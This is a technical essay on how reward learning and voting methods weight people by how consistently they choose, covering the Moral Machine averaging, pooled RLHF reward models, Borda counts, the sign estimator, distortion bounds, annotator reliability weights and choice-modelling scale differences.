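Greaves defends Harsanyi by arguing that "well-being" had no precise quantitative meaning before decision theory, so he was entitled to use lotteries to give it one. Her defence deals with the scale within one person's life and sets aside comparisons between people. Fleurbaey and Mongin defend him differently. They start from an observer who already adds up well-being, and assume that this observer's ranking can be extended to lotteries in a way that meets Harsanyi's conditions. They prove that anyone else who meets those conditions must also rank outcomes by a weighted sum of the same well-being numbers, but concede that the proof does not make the weights equal.

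Under the formal definition of utilitarianism, multiplying everyone's well-being by the same positive number doesn't change the theory, but giving each person a different multiplier does. Separate fitting gives each person a different multiplier, $\beta_i$. Some versions of Harsanyi's theorem reach equal weights by adding an axiom of anonymity, which makes people interchangeable. But the axiom can't establish a common unit, because swapping Ana's utility numbers with Ben's is a fair test of impartiality only if a unit already means the same for both.

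The problem can be avoided if society's preferences depart from expected utility. Mononen's *Observable Interpersonal Utility Comparisons* studies rules that evaluate each option using whichever weights in a range give it the lowest value. One example is a mixture of average utility and the utility of the worst-off person. If Ana starts out worse off than Ben and her prospects improve while his stay the same, each improvement counts for more before she overtakes him than after, because at first it also raises the minimum. An observer who sees where this change occurs learns when the two are equally well off, and two such points at different levels determine the exchange rate between their units of utility.

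Mononen proves that society's preferences determine both the weights and the utilities, up to a common scale, if and only if every transfer that helps one person and hurts another changes welfare in some situation. Pure utilitarianism fails this condition because some transfers always cancel out in a weighted sum. Mononen calls pure utilitarianism a "knife-edge case" because adding any concern for the worst-off makes it possible to determine the weights and utilities again.

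The result requires an observer who already knows how society ranks lotteries. An assistant that plans Saturdays for Carla, Dev and Emma has only their individual choices and is trying to construct the group's ranking from them. Mononen's method could recover the comparisons implicit in an existing social ranking, but only if someone has already made them.

### The Moral Machine voting system

In *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017) fitted rewards separately for over a million people. Their data came from the Moral Machine, a website that asks visitors which of two groups a self-driving car with failed brakes should sacrifice. The options differ in 23 features, such as whether the victims are passengers or pedestrians, whether they are crossing legally, and how many are women, athletes or dogs. The data set contains 18,254,285 comparisons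 by 1,303,778 people, or about 14 each.

The researchers modelled each voter's utility for an option as a weighted sum of its features plus bell-curve noise, and found the weights that made that voter's choices most probable. They fixed the variance of the noise at the same value for everyone. If a voter's true weights are $w_i$ and the noise in their comparisons has standard deviation $\sigma_i$, a model that sets the standard deviation to 1 recovers $w_i/\sigma_i$. The researchers then took the plain mean across all *N* voters:

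$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_i \frac{w_i}{\sigma_i}$$

This is the sum of fitted rewards again, divided by *N*, with $1/\sigma_i$ in place of $\beta_i$. No step in the procedure measures a voter's noise or adjusts for differences in consistency.

Noothigattu and colleagues' stated ideal was to average the voters' probabilities of ranking the options each way, "giving equal importance to each voter". For two options, this means averaging choice probabilities, so no voter can contribute more than 100%. They saw no straightforward way to compute the best summary of that average, so they used utilities as a proxy and proved that the mean of the weights is the best single summary of the mean utility. The proof doesn't correct for unequal noise, because the mean utility already contains each voter's $1/\sigma_i$, which gives consistent voters more weight.

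Averaging choice probabilities and adding fitted utilities can produce different winners. Suppose one voter picks A 97% of the time and two others each pick B 80% of the time. The average probability of choosing A is 46%, so B wins. Under the bell-curve model, the same choices give utility differences between A and B of 1.88, −0.84 and −0.84, which add up to +0.20, so A wins.

Such disagreements seem to have been rare. On 3,000 test dilemmas, the researchers compared the averaged model's pick with the winner of a Borda count, which awards points by rank, on the averaged probabilities. The two matched in 98.2% of dilemmas with two options and 95.1% with ten, so large utilities seldom overturned a result that capped each voter's influence. However, both methods used the same fitted weights, so the match rate doesn't measure how often the answer would change if the analysts knew each voter's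 noise. The simulations don't measure this either, because they gave every voter the same noise variance.

The small number of comparisons per voter is another problem. With 14 comparisons and 23 features, some set of weights will usually favor the option the voter chose in every comparison, and multiplying those weights by ten improves the fit further. No finite estimate is then best, as with a Carla who never wavers. The paper describes no penalty on large weights, so for many voters the size of the estimate may have depended on when the fitting software stopped. Noothigattu and colleagues acknowledge that 14 comparisons may be too few for accurate models. They point to later work by Kim and colleagues, who treat voters' weights as draws from a common distribution. This would make the extreme estimates smaller, but a fitted weight would still combine taste and noise.

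The researchers also recognise that some visitors may have been poorly informed or answered too quickly, but they believe that "much of this noise cancels out" when the system averages across voters. Random errors in the estimates do tend to cancel. But a careless voter's fitted weights are also systematically smaller, and averaging does not correct this. That voter therefore has less influence on the average, which is harmless only if the covariance condition holds.

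*Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?* (Feffer, Heidari and Lipton, 2023) criticises the averaging on different grounds. It assumes that the majority and the minority each report a weight vector of length 1, which rules out any difference in consistency. Even then, the minority wins less than its share of the disputed cases, and the shortfall grows as the two groups' preferences diverge. In the paper's model, a 40% minority whose vector is at right angles to the majority's wins 37% of disputes. If we drop the assumption of equal lengths and make the minority twice as consistent, it wins 59%. If we make the majority twice as consistent, the minority wins 20%. In this example, a twofold difference in consistency changes the result far more than the flaw the paper identifies.

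These weights don't arise in some related work. *Utilitarian Distortion Under Probabilistic Voting* (2026) gives all voters the same β and keeps every utility between 0 and 1, so unequal consistency can't arise. Other systems avoid the weights by combining rankings instead of rewards. Feffer and colleagues describe a food-donation project, which several of the Moral Machine researchers worked on, where the designers fitted a model to each stakeholder's comparisons and aggregated the resulting preferences by Borda count. *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) pairs Boltzmann-rational reward learning with voting rules that use only each person's ordering of the options. Multiplying a person's rewards by β leaves their ordering unchanged, so consistent choosers get no extra weight from the size of their fitted rewards. But an ordering also omits how strongly a person prefers one option to another,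 and including that information was the reason for adding rewards instead of voting.

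## What happens when one reward model is fitted to everyone

Developers of language models usually gather comparisons from many annotators, ignore who made which choice, and fit a single reward model to all the comparisons. In *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, a survey of work that applies voting theory to human feedback, Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) say that this pooled fitting assumes annotators are interchangeable and their disagreements are noise around a common truth. Consistent choosers still gain influence from pooled fitting, but much less than when an analyst fits a reward function to each person and adds the results.

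### Pooling choices without names

If the assistant pools equal numbers of solo Saturdays from Carla, Dev and Emma, the library's share is

$$\frac{0.95 + 0.20 + 0.20}{3} = 0.45$$

The log-odds are −0.20, so the assistant picks the park. Adding separately fitted rewards gave the library a margin of 0.17. The friends' choices are the same in both cases, but the assistant now averages them before converting to log-odds instead of after.

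The order matters because a choice probability can't exceed 100%, so no one can pull the average more than 50 points from an even split. Carla pulls it 45 points one way, and each friend pulls it 30 points the other way. She needs more than twice a friend's pull to beat both of them, and hers is only 1.5 times as large, whereas her log-odds were 2.12 times a friend's. Even if she never wavered, she would lose by 50 points to 60. Under separate fitting, she would then have decided every outing alone.

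Pooling doesn't always produce a reversal. In the population where 40% prefer A with a β of 2 and 60% prefer B with a β of 1, people choose A 51.4% of the time, so the pooled model still favours A. For that to happen, the minority must make up 37.8% of the population, up from one third.

A margin that small can still matter. Halpern and colleagues explain that training multiplies each answer's probability by exp(tilt strength × reward), where the developer sets the tilt strength. The fitted reward difference here is 0.055, so if a language model starts out equally likely to give A or B, a tilt strength of 20 makes it give A 75% of the time.

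The cap also doesn't prevent people whose choices are very noisy from being outweighed. Someone who picks their favourite 55% of the time moves the average by only 5 points, so Carla outweighs eight such people.

### How much influence consistency buys

Real reward models have to generalise across many comparisons. Suppose a reward is a weighted sum of an answer's features, such as its length and accuracy. Let $X$ be the list of feature differences between two answers, and let $v_i$ be person *i*'s fitted reward vector, which is $\beta_i$ times their true feature weights. Their log-odds are then $X \cdot v_i$, the sum of each difference times its weight. With unlimited data from *n* people, pooled fitting finds the single vector $\hat v$ that satisfies

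$$\mathbb{E}[\sigma(X \cdot \hat v)\,X] = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \mathbb{E}[\sigma(X \cdot v_i)\,X]$$

where σ is the logistic function. The left side describes how the single model's choices vary with the features, and the right side describes the same thing for the crowd.

In *The Sign Estimator*, Ali Aouad, Aymane El Gadarri and Vivek Farias prove that if the feature differences follow a normal distribution centred on zero, then

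$$\hat v \propto \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \mathbb{E}[\sigma'(X \cdot v_i)]\, v_i$$

For standard normal differences, the result follows from applying Stein's lemma to both sides of the fitting equation. The lemma is the identity $\mathbb{E}[g(X \cdot v)X] = \mathbb{E}[g'(X \cdot v)]\,v$, which holds for any smooth function *g* that doesn't grow too fast.

The slope σ′ equals σ(1 − σ), which is also the variance of a single choice. It peaks at 1/4 when the person is equally likely to choose either answer and approaches zero when the choice is nearly certain. Pooled fitting therefore multiplies each person's vector by a number that falls as they become more consistent. But their vector also gets longer, so we need the product of this number and the vector's length.

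Let *s* be the length of a person's vector. With standard normal feature differences, $X \cdot v_i$ has the same distribution as *sZ*, where *Z* is a standard normal number, so the length of their contribution is

$$s \cdot \mathbb{E}[\sigma'(sZ)]$$

| Length *s* | How often they pick the answer they prefer | Multiplier | Influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 60% | 0.236 | 0.118 |
| 1 | 68% | 0.207 | 0.207 |
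| 2 | 78% | 0.151 | 0.303 |
| 4 | 87% | 0.091 | 0.365 |
| 10 | 95% | 0.039 | 0.393 |

For small *s* the influence is about *s*/4, so doubling someone's β doubles their influence, as it does under separate fitting. To find the upper limit, substitute *u* = *sz* in the integral, with φ as the standard normal density:

$$s\int \sigma'(sz)\,\varphi(z)\,dz = \int \sigma'(u)\,\varphi(u/s)\,du$$

As *s* grows, φ(*u*/*s*) rises towards φ(0), which is 0.399. The area under σ′ is 1, so the whole expression also rises towards 0.399. Influence therefore always increases with consistency, but never exceeds that limit.

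*The Sign Estimator* is therefore wrong to claim that pooled fitting ignores the most consistent users. The October 2025 version bases this claim on the statement that this product tends to zero, but only the multiplier does, and the vector grows in proportion. The paper's two-option example agrees with this calculation. When the majority pick their favourite 73% of the time, a minority who always pick theirs win once they exceed 31.6% of the population. If pooling ignored them, they would lose at any share below 100%. The summary of the 2026 conference version makes the weaker claim that the standard approach can give strong preferences too little influence, which is correct if the goal is the average of the fitted rewards.

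Suppose two people's vectors are at right angles, with lengths of 10 and 1. Adding the vectors gives a direction 6° from the first person's, while pooling gives one 28° away. If both people care equally and differ only in noise, the right direction is 45° from each, so pooling comes closer. If the first person really cares ten times as much, the 6° direction is correct and pooling gives that person too little influence.

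Pooled fitting does not correspond to a fixed value of ρ, the share of consistency that an analyst credits to caring. Influence grows as if ρ were 0.55 between lengths of 1 and 2, and as if ρ were 0.08 between lengths of 4 and 10. These values follow from the shape of the logistic curve.

They also depend on which answers the developer shows people. With the comparisons in the table, the person with length 10 has 1.9 times the influence of the person with length 1. If the feature differences between answers were a tenth as large, the ratio would be 8.3. Even consistent people are uncertain when answers are this similar, so their choice probabilities stay on the steep part of the curve, where β has its full effect. A developer who collects harder comparisons to get more informative data also gives consistent annotators more relative weight.

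### Several options and the Borda count

When a reward model can give each option any score, fitting it to everyone's pooled choices ranks the options by how often they win against randomly drawn rivals. At the best fit, each option's predicted win rate equals its observed win rate, and a higher reward means a higher predicted win rate. This is the Borda count, a voting rule from the eighteenth century. Halpern and colleagues trace versions of the result to Ernst Zermelo's work on pairwise comparisons, and credit Anand Siththaranjan and colleagues with restating it for reinforcement learning from human feedback.

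In a Borda count, options that no annotator is choosing between today can affect the outcome. Suppose the friends' records also include a zoo, and each possible pair of places comes up equally often. All three pick the library over the zoo 95% of the time. It follows from their earlier choices that Carla is indifferent between the park and the zoo, while Dev and Emma each pick the park over the zoo 98.7% of the time:

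| Place | Wins against the other of library and park | Wins against the zoo | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Library | 45% | 95% | 70.0% |
| Park | 55% | 82.5% | 68.7% |

The pooled model now ranks the library first, although the park still wins their direct comparison. Dev's preference for the park over the library is worth 30 points when he compares them directly, but only 3.7 points when he compares each with the zoo, because he hardly ever picks the zoo. Carla's preference for the library is worth 45 points in both cases. The cap on each choice still holds, but how much of a person's reward difference it hides depends on the other options.

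Halpern and colleagues say that the Borda count favours broadly acceptable answers over polarising ones. Their claim describes how the count treats choice frequencies. A middling frequency may come from people who find an answer moderately good or from people who choose carelessly, and the count treats both the same way.

### Counting majorities instead

*The Sign Estimator* proposes fitting the reward function whose predicted winner agrees with as many individual choices as possible, instead of matching choice frequencies. A near-certain prediction counts no more than a narrow one.

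The argument for this estimator assumes that people's rewards are distributed symmetrically around the population average. If the average reward difference between two answers is zero, then for everyone who leans one way, someone else leans equally far the other way, and their choice probabilities average 50%. Raising the average reward difference raises everyone's probability of choosing the first answer. A majority therefore chooses whichever answer has the higher average reward, and the reward function that agrees with the most choices ranks the answers correctly. Normally distributed tastes, which are standard in economic models of choice, satisfy the symmetry assumption.

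Aouad and colleagues tested the method on 200 simulated people, each based on one person's answers to about 500 survey questions. The language model GPT-4o-mini estimated how likely each simulated person was to prefer one answer to the other in 43,834 pairs of answers from Anthropic's helpfulness data. The researchers fitted a reward vector to each simulated person's probabilities and treated the average of these vectors as the true value. They then simulated choices and estimated that average from the choices alone.

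The standard method's vector was about 63° from the average, and the sign estimator's was about 41° away, where 0° would be perfect and 90° would mean no relation. The standard method disagreed with the average about which answer was better about 12% of the time, compared with 8% for the sign estimator. When the researchers exaggerated the differences between personas, both methods did worse and the gap widened, with disagreement at 18% for the standard method and 11% for the sign estimator. The sign estimator also beat a method that sorts users into a few groups and fits a reward model to each, even though the sign estimator doesn't use information about who made which choice. The data did not satisfy the symmetry assumption, so the sign estimator seems to tolerate some violation of it.

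The experiment's "true average" is an average of fitted rewards, because the underlying model uses the same noise scale for every persona. A persona to which GPT-4o-mini assigns near-certain preferences gets a long reward vector and therefore more weight in that average. The gains show better recovery of $\sum_i \beta_i R_i$, not of $\sum_i R_i$.

The symmetry argument can still hold under unequal noise if true rewards are symmetric and β is independent of them. The majority of people at any given β then choose the answer with the higher average true reward, so the majority of everyone does too. The argument fails if consistency and preference are linked. For example, if half of people prefer A with a β of 2 and the other half prefer B equally strongly with a β of 1, the average true rewards are tied, but people choose A 57.5% of the time. On a single pair of options, the sign estimator always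 agrees with standard pooling, because both pick the option that people chose more often.

### Strong minorities and consistent minorities

Research on pooled fitting often illustrates its failures with a minority with strong preferences that loses to a majority with weak ones. In one example from *The Sign Estimator*, 70% of users prefer option 1 by 1 unit and the other 30% prefer the alternative by *M* units. If *M* = 4, option 1 is worse by 0.5 units on average, but users choose it slightly more than half the time, so the pooled model picks it. The model still picks option 1 as *M* grows, even though the harm to the minority increases.

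The conclusion that the pooled model picked wrongly depends on everyone having the same noise. The same choices have another explanation:

| | 70% of users | 30% of users | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of choosing option 1 | 73% | 2% | 52% |
| Reward difference if β = 1 for everyone | +1 | −4 | −0.5 |
| Reward difference if everyone cares equally | +1 | −1 | +0.4 |

In the last row, the minority has a β of 4. Option 1 is then better for the population, so pooled fitting selected the better option. A minority that appears to have strong preferences in this example may only be choosing more consistently.

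In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) measured how badly pooled fitting can perform. They define an alignment method's distortion as the best achievable average utility divided by the average utility the method achieves, in the worst possible population. Utilities lie between 0 and 1, and every user has the same β, so β determines how consistently users choose when their preference is as strong as possible. At β = 5, a user whose two options differ in utility by 1 chooses the better one 99.3% of the time.

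They prove that if each user makes only one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

$$\frac{\beta}{2} \cdot \frac{1 + e^{-\beta}}{1 - e^{-\beta}}$$

which is about 2.5 at β = 5. In some population, any method then achieves no more than about 40% of the best average utility. The problem is that one anonymous choice per person leaves very different populations looking the same. In the 70/30 example, people choose option 1 51.7% of the time. A population in which everyone is almost indifferent and chooses option 1 with that same probability would produce identical data. Its average fitted reward is +0.07, compared with −0.5 for the 70/30 population.

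Standard pooled fitting does worse than this unavoidable minimum. Gölz and colleagues show that when the language model is free to give any answer, the worst-case distortion from standard fitting is at least roughly β and at most on the order of β². In practice, developers also keep the trained model close to its original behaviour, and under that constraint the distortion can grow exponentially with β. For some ways of sampling the comparisons, the distortion has no limit. Nash learning from human feedback, which looks for a mix of answers that no other permitted mix beats on average, keeps the distortion near β/2 with or without the constraint.

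These guarantees hold when everyone has the same β. If β differs between people, two populations can make the same choices even though different answers are best for them. Asking each person many times wouldn't solve this, because it would reveal only each person's utilities multiplied by their β. It would distinguish the 70/30 population from the nearly indifferent one, since the same people would keep opposing option 1.

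Other work on pooled data has a similar goal. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* argues that a single model for several types of user should follow their average reward, and that finding this average requires more information about the annotators. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2026) also aims to estimate a population average, and notes that choices alone are not always enough to identify it.

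### One reward with a separate β for each person

A second way to pool choices is to keep track of who made each one. In *Finding the Signal in the Spam*, Shejole, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) apply the Boltzmann-rational model to crowdworkers who share one reward function but differ in β. Their β runs from 1 for an ideal annotator, through 0 for a spammer who clicks at random, to −1 for an adversary who tends to pick the worse item. They report that Jin and colleagues proposed a model with the same formula in 2020, along with a bell-curve version.

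This assumption makes it possible to identify the ratios between workers' coefficients, which separate fitting couldn't do. The products $\beta_i r_j$ of worker *i*'s coefficient and item *j*'s reward form a table with one row per worker and one column per item. Because the rewards are the same in every row, the rows are multiples of each other, so the table has rank one. If Fay's log-odds are 2 for A over B and 1 for B over C, while Gus's are 1 and 0.5, her β must be twice his. Only the overall scale remains undetermined for the group, and Shejole and colleagues fix it by scaling the rewards to a standard size.

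The choices alone also can't determine the signs of the rewards and coefficients. If we reverse all of them, every choice probability stays the same, but the labels "honest" and "adversary" swap between workers. To decide which version is right, we need an assumption from outside the choices, such as that most workers are honest.

Their algorithm starts with a guess and alternates between two steps until the estimates settle. It estimates each worker's β from how well their choices match the current rewards, then re-estimates the rewards with each choice weighted by the worker's β. Choices by a worker with a β near zero barely affect the rewards, and if a worker's β is negative, picking an item lowers its estimated reward.

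This is useful against spammers, but it can't accommodate people who want different things. Add a third worker, Ida, whose favourite is B:

| Worker | Picks A over B | Picks B over C | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fay | 88% | 73% | 2, 1 |
| Gus | 73% | 62% | 1, 0.5 |
| Ida | 27% | 88% | −1, 2 |

Ida is as decisive as Fay and her taste is ordinary, but her row isn't a multiple of Fay's and Gus's. If the shared reward keeps the differences of 2 and 1 that fit Fay and Gus, the best-fitting β for Ida is about −0.07, close to the 0 of someone who clicks at random. A fourth worker with exactly the reverse of Fay's preferences would get a β of −1, and the algorithm would treat her choices as evidence for the items she dislikes.

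The result is starker for Carla, Dev and Emma because they face only one comparison. A model with one shared reward fits their choices perfectly whether it treats the park as better and Carla as the adversary, or the library as better and her friends as the adversaries. It can't represent the obvious explanation that Carla likes the library and her friends like the park.

The assumption that everyone has the same reward function therefore identifies β. Choice modellers relied on a similar assumption when they attributed a common multiplier in shoppers' weights to noise. If Fay cares twice as much as Gus about the same things, her row will also be twice his, and her fitted β will make her look twice as reliable.

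### Weight as evidence and weight as interest

Giving consistent people more weight is sound statistics when they are reporting on something that is true for everyone. Suppose the friends disagree about whether the library or the park closes first. On questions like this, Carla is right 95% of the time and Dev and Emma are each right 80% of the time, and they make their mistakes independently. Carla says it's the library and the others say it's the park. If both answers were equally likely beforehand, the odds are

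$$\frac{0.95}{0.05} : \left(\frac{0.80}{0.20}\right)^2 = 19 : 16$$

Carla has a 54% chance of being right. The logarithms of the two sides are 2.94 and 2.77, which differ by 0.17. The assistant got these same numbers when it added separately fitted rewards, and chose the library because of them.

That sum is a correct way to combine evidence. Using it to decide where three friends should spend Saturday is correct only if Carla's log-odds measure how much she cares. Dev's occasional trips to the library make his choices weaker evidence about closing times, but they don't make a wasted Saturday less disappointing for him.

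When people share a reward function, ignoring their differences in β does little harm. Everyone with a positive β is more likely to choose the better option, so the majority of pooled choices favors the better option in every pair. Weighting by β mainly lets the analyst reach the same accuracy with fewer comparisons. When people want different things, however, the weights also determine whose preferences the fitted model favors.

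Human feedback on language models mixes evidence about a common standard, such as an annotator marking an answer as factually wrong, with what may be expressions of taste, such as preferring a blunt tone to a gentle one. A pooled reward model is fitted to both as comparisons of the same form, and nothing in them shows whether a consistent annotator should count for more.

### Weighting annotators by reliability

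Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that developers should check whether annotations express real preferences before combining them. They draw on public opinion research going back to Philip Converse. In 1964, he found that many people gave nearly unrelated answers when interviewers repeated a political question months later, perhaps because they had no opinion to report.

They propose testing whether an annotator gives the same response when a question is repeated, reworded or shown with its options in a different order. Developers would exclude or downweight responses that appear to have no preference behind them, and train on more stable ones. When they removed highly inconsistent annotators from existing data, the majority verdict on harmfulness changed for 18.6% of prompts, and average ratings moved by more than 13 points on a 100-point scale.

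This test handles dissent better than the shared-reward model does, because it compares Ida with her own earlier answers. She would pass however much she disagreed with Fay. Ghafouri and colleagues also accept that someone who picks A in 75% of contexts may have a real but weak preference that is worth using. They object to treating that person like someone with no preference, or like someone who responds to the wording.

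But repeated answers can't distinguish a person who cares little from one who cares a lot but answers carelessly. Downweighting both treats their inconsistency as a sign of weak preferences, which is true only of the first.

Reliability weights also add to the influence that consistent people already have. If everyone in the 40/60 population cares equally and the developer weights each person by their β, the share of weighted choices that favour A rises from 51.4% to 61.9%. B is better for this population, so the weighting makes an existing error worse. With separately fitted rewards, β would increase both the size of a person's reward and their weight, so their influence would grow with the square of β. If the differences in consistency came entirely from caring, weighting the pooled choices would instead move the result in the right direction, by restoring some of the influence that the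 cap removes.

Ghafouri and colleagues also report that the changed verdicts are systematically biased in one direction, so inconsistent annotators don't simply scatter around the same average as everyone else. In their data, consistency is linked to what people say they want. With a link like this, the option with the highest total fitted reward can be the wrong one.

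## Where choice noise comes from, and who chooses more consistently

Ben takes tomato soup on 80% of days and lentil on the other 20%. The Boltzmann-rational model summarises his lentil days in a single number, β, but doesn't explain them. He may misjudge the soups, pick without looking, or find it too much trouble to check which is better that day. He may also be responding to something the canteen didn't record, or simply want different soups on different days. Any of these would produce the same record, but they have different implications for how much the soup matters to him.

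### Misperception and carelessness

In Thurstone's account of choice, people whose impressions of the options fluctuate less have a higher β. Whether their choices also reflect intensity depends on where the fluctuation enters. Suppose Ben judges the quality *q* of each soup with some error *e*, then multiplies his judgement by *w*, which is how much he cares about quality. He picks tomato when

$$w(q_T + e_T) > w(q_L + e_L)$$

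and *w* cancels. Doubling *w* doubles his reward difference, but it doubles the noise too, so β halves and his choices stay the same. They reveal how well he can taste the difference, and nothing about how much he minds it. If the error instead enters after the multiplication, when he compares the two rewards, doubling *w* does make him more consistent. His lunches can't tell us which of these is true.

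Carelessness works differently, because a careless choice ignores reward. Suppose Ben would always take tomato if he looked, but on two days in five he grabs a bowl at random. He gets tomato on 60% of days by looking and on another 20% by luck, which matches his record. Someone who grabs at random on one day in ten gets their preferred bowl 95% of the time, like Ana. Such slips limit the log-odds, which can't exceed 2.94 with one random pick in ten, however much the person cares.

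Tired people slip more often, so the ceiling on their consistency drops over a long questionnaire. Careless answers may also come from someone who doesn't care about the questionnaire but does care about the outcome. An annotator paid per comparison may rush because the answer won't affect them, then care a lot about the same difference when they use the language model themselves.

### The cost of paying attention

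In *Rational Inattention to Discrete Choices* (2015), the economists Filip Matějka and Alisdair McKay derived the Boltzmann formula by assuming that information takes effort to get. The person doesn't know which option is better and decides how much effort to put into finding out.

Take two options, one of which is better by *d*, and suppose each is equally likely to be the better one. By looking more carefully, the person raises the probability *p* of choosing the better option. Matějka and McKay measure information by how much it reduces uncertainty, and charge λ per unit. The person therefore maximises

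$$p\,d - \lambda\left[\ln 2 + p\ln p + (1-p)\ln(1-p)\right]$$

The bracket is zero at *p* = 1/2, where the person has learnt nothing, and rises to ln 2 at certainty. Setting the derivative with respect to *p* to zero gives

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = \frac{d}{\lambda}$$

This is the log-odds formula again, with β = 1/λ. A person for whom information is cheap has a high β. Here are three people, with the information each one gathers:

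| Cost λ | β | Reward difference *d* | Picks the better option | Information gathered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 73% | 0.16 bits |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 88% | 0.47 bits |
| 0.5 | 2 | 1 | 88% | 0.47 bits |

The person with a reward difference of 2 and a cost of 1 cares twice as much as the person above, gathers about three times as much information and chooses more consistently. In this model, caring produces consistency through the reward difference, while β stays at 1 for both people. Their log-odds of 2 and 1 correctly reflect how much they care, so an analyst who adds their fitted rewards gives them the right weights.

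The person whose information costs 0.5 makes the same choices while caring only half as much. Differences in β still come entirely from differences in information cost, which varies for many reasons, such as time pressure, reading in a second language, or unfamiliarity with the subject. Rational inattention therefore justifies treating greater consistency as greater caring only among people with the same information cost.

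How much people care about a choice may also be linked to how much effort they need to judge the options. Someone who loves soup may have learnt to judge a pot at a glance, which lowers λ. Their strong preference then counts twice in a sum of fitted rewards, once directly and once through the lower λ.

Expectations also matter, because a person who is already fairly sure which option is better may not look at all. Suppose lentil is better by 1 unit on 75% of days and worse by 1 unit on the rest, and λ is 1. In Matějka and McKay's model, looking isn't worthwhile at these stakes for anyone more than 73% sure in advance, so this person takes lentil every day and their fitted reward is infinite. If the differences double to 2 units, looking becomes worthwhile and the person avoids lentil on some of the days when it is worse. Their share of lentil drops to 83%, which gives log-odds of 1.57, so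 they appear to care less even though they care twice as much.

### Unrecorded influences and changing preferences

McFadden's explanation of choice noise doesn't require anyone to make a mistake. Ben may take lentil soup on exactly the days when a friend has saved him a seat at the lentil counter. The canteen records which soup he takes but not whether he had a seat saved, so his sensible choices look random.

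On this reading, β depends on how strongly the unrecorded influences affect the person. If Ben came to care twice as much about everything at lunch, company included, his reward difference and his noise would both double and the record would stay the same. His fitted reward therefore measures how much soup matters to him compared with the other things that affect his lunch, not compared with how much it matters to Ana.

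Measured choice noise also depends on which features the analyst records. If a survey lists the features that young buyers look at but omits one that older buyers rely on, the older buyers will seem erratic. Adding that feature would raise their estimated β even if their choices stayed the same.

Unrecorded influences can't explain all the noise, though. In *The Generalized Multinomial Logit Model*, Fiebig and colleagues point out that people in repeated choice experiments will pick A over B, then later pick B over an improved A. They conclude that some randomness must lie within the person.

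That randomness may still reflect changes in what the person wants. Suppose Ben prefers tomato soup to lentil by 5 units on 80% of days and lentil by 5 units on the rest, while Ana prefers lentil by 1 unit on 95% of days and tomato by 1 unit on the rest. Both always choose the soup they prefer that day. On average, tomato is better for Ben by 3 units and lentil is better for Ana by 0.9, so a canteen that can serve only one soup should serve tomato. But the fitted rewards are 1.39 for him and 2.94 for her, which would favor lentil.

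### One person, several values of β

Most of these causes depend on the task as well as the person. In their survey of reinforcement learning from human feedback, Liu, Shi and Sun list expertise, attention, values and consistency among the ways annotators differ. They add that one annotator may be highly reliable on some types of prompt and much less reliable on others, which a single β per person can't represent.

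β also changes with the form of the feedback. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards from Multiple Feedback Types* (2022) covers people who teach a robot through demonstrations, comparisons, physical corrections and emergency stops. In simulations and a user study, fitting a coefficient to real data for each type of feedback gave better rewards than assuming a default value, and overestimating people's rationality could do serious damage. If one group of users mostly gives demonstrations and another mostly answers comparisons, their fitted rewards may therefore differ in size even if the people themselves don't differ at all.

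### How much consistency varies

Choice modellers have the most data on differences in β, which they call scale. Fiebig and colleagues fitted models with and without scale differences to ten surveys about medical tests, mobile phones, pizza delivery, holidays and charge cards, in which each respondent made 4 to 32 choices. A model with scale differences fitted best in all ten data sets by two measures that penalise extra parameters heavily, and in eight by a third, more lenient measure.

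One survey asked Ashkenazi Jews, who have an unusually high risk of carrying Tay–Sachs disease, whether they would take a genetic test for it, a test for cystic fibrosis, both or neither. The options varied in cost, accuracy and whether a doctor recommended them. According to the 2008 working paper, a respondent at the 90th percentile of scale would have all their weights scaled up by 57%, and one at the 10th percentile would have them scaled down by 46%, so the ratio between the two scale factors is 2.9. The same calculation with the paper's estimates for a cervical screening survey and a holiday survey gives ratios of about 8 and 11.

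The extremes are further apart than these percentiles suggest. Of the 328 people in one pizza survey, 24 chose the pizza with fresher ingredients every time, and 27 always chose the cheaper one. Fitting each person's choices separately, without a correction, would give these people an infinite weight on freshness or price. At the other extreme, about a third of respondents chose so unpredictably that a model of random guessing generally fitted their choices better than the standard model of varied tastes.

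But Hess and Rose's objection applies to all these ratios, which may partly reflect how much the decision matters to each person. Fiebig and colleagues found that scale differences alone accounted for a larger share of the improvement in fit for medical tests and mobile phones than for pizzas, holidays and charge cards. They tentatively suggest that complex options produce larger differences in noise. For the medical tests, it seems at least as plausible that the stakes vary more from person to person. A genetic test matters far more to someone planning a family than to someone who isn't, while few people have much at stake in choosing a pizza.

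### Mistaking weak preferences for noise

Davis, Burton and Kragt (2016), in *Discrete choice models*, warn that analysts who allow for differences in noise can misread what people want. In one example, they simulated two groups of 5,000 people choosing among options with four features, so the true preferences and noise levels are known. Group A cared about all four features, while group B cared about only two, half as strongly as group A did, and had 1.8 times as much noise.

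When Davis and colleagues let the groups differ in scale, a standard test showed no sign that their preferences differed (p = 0.9995). Group A's estimated scale was 3.2 times group B's. Noise accounts for a factor of only 1.8, and most of the rest comes from group B caring half as much. But an analyst who saw only the test and the estimate would conclude that group B wants the same things and chooses much more erratically. Multiplying group B's weights by 3.2 to correct for noise would then erase a real difference in intensity.

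Something similar happened with real data from 318 people who chose between plans to protect shorebirds. Davis and colleagues compared 68 respondents who seemed to have answered at random with the other 250. The test narrowly failed to reject that both groups had the same preferences (p = 0.08), but only because the model could shrink the 68 people's weights almost to zero. Those people may have had no interest in where the birds lived, or they may have cared but clicked through the survey without reading it. In either case, they would barely affect a sum of fitted rewards.

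Another of their surveys comes closer to isolating noise. Fifty-two Chilean fishers looked at lists of reasons for not monitoring their fishing grounds and picked the most important and the least important reason on each list. The estimated scale was 2.7 times as high for the "most important" choices as for the "least important" ones. The same people judged the same reasons, so a difference in how much they cared is an unlikely explanation. The wording of a question can apparently change β by nearly as much as the gap between the 90th and 10th percentiles in the genetic-testing survey.

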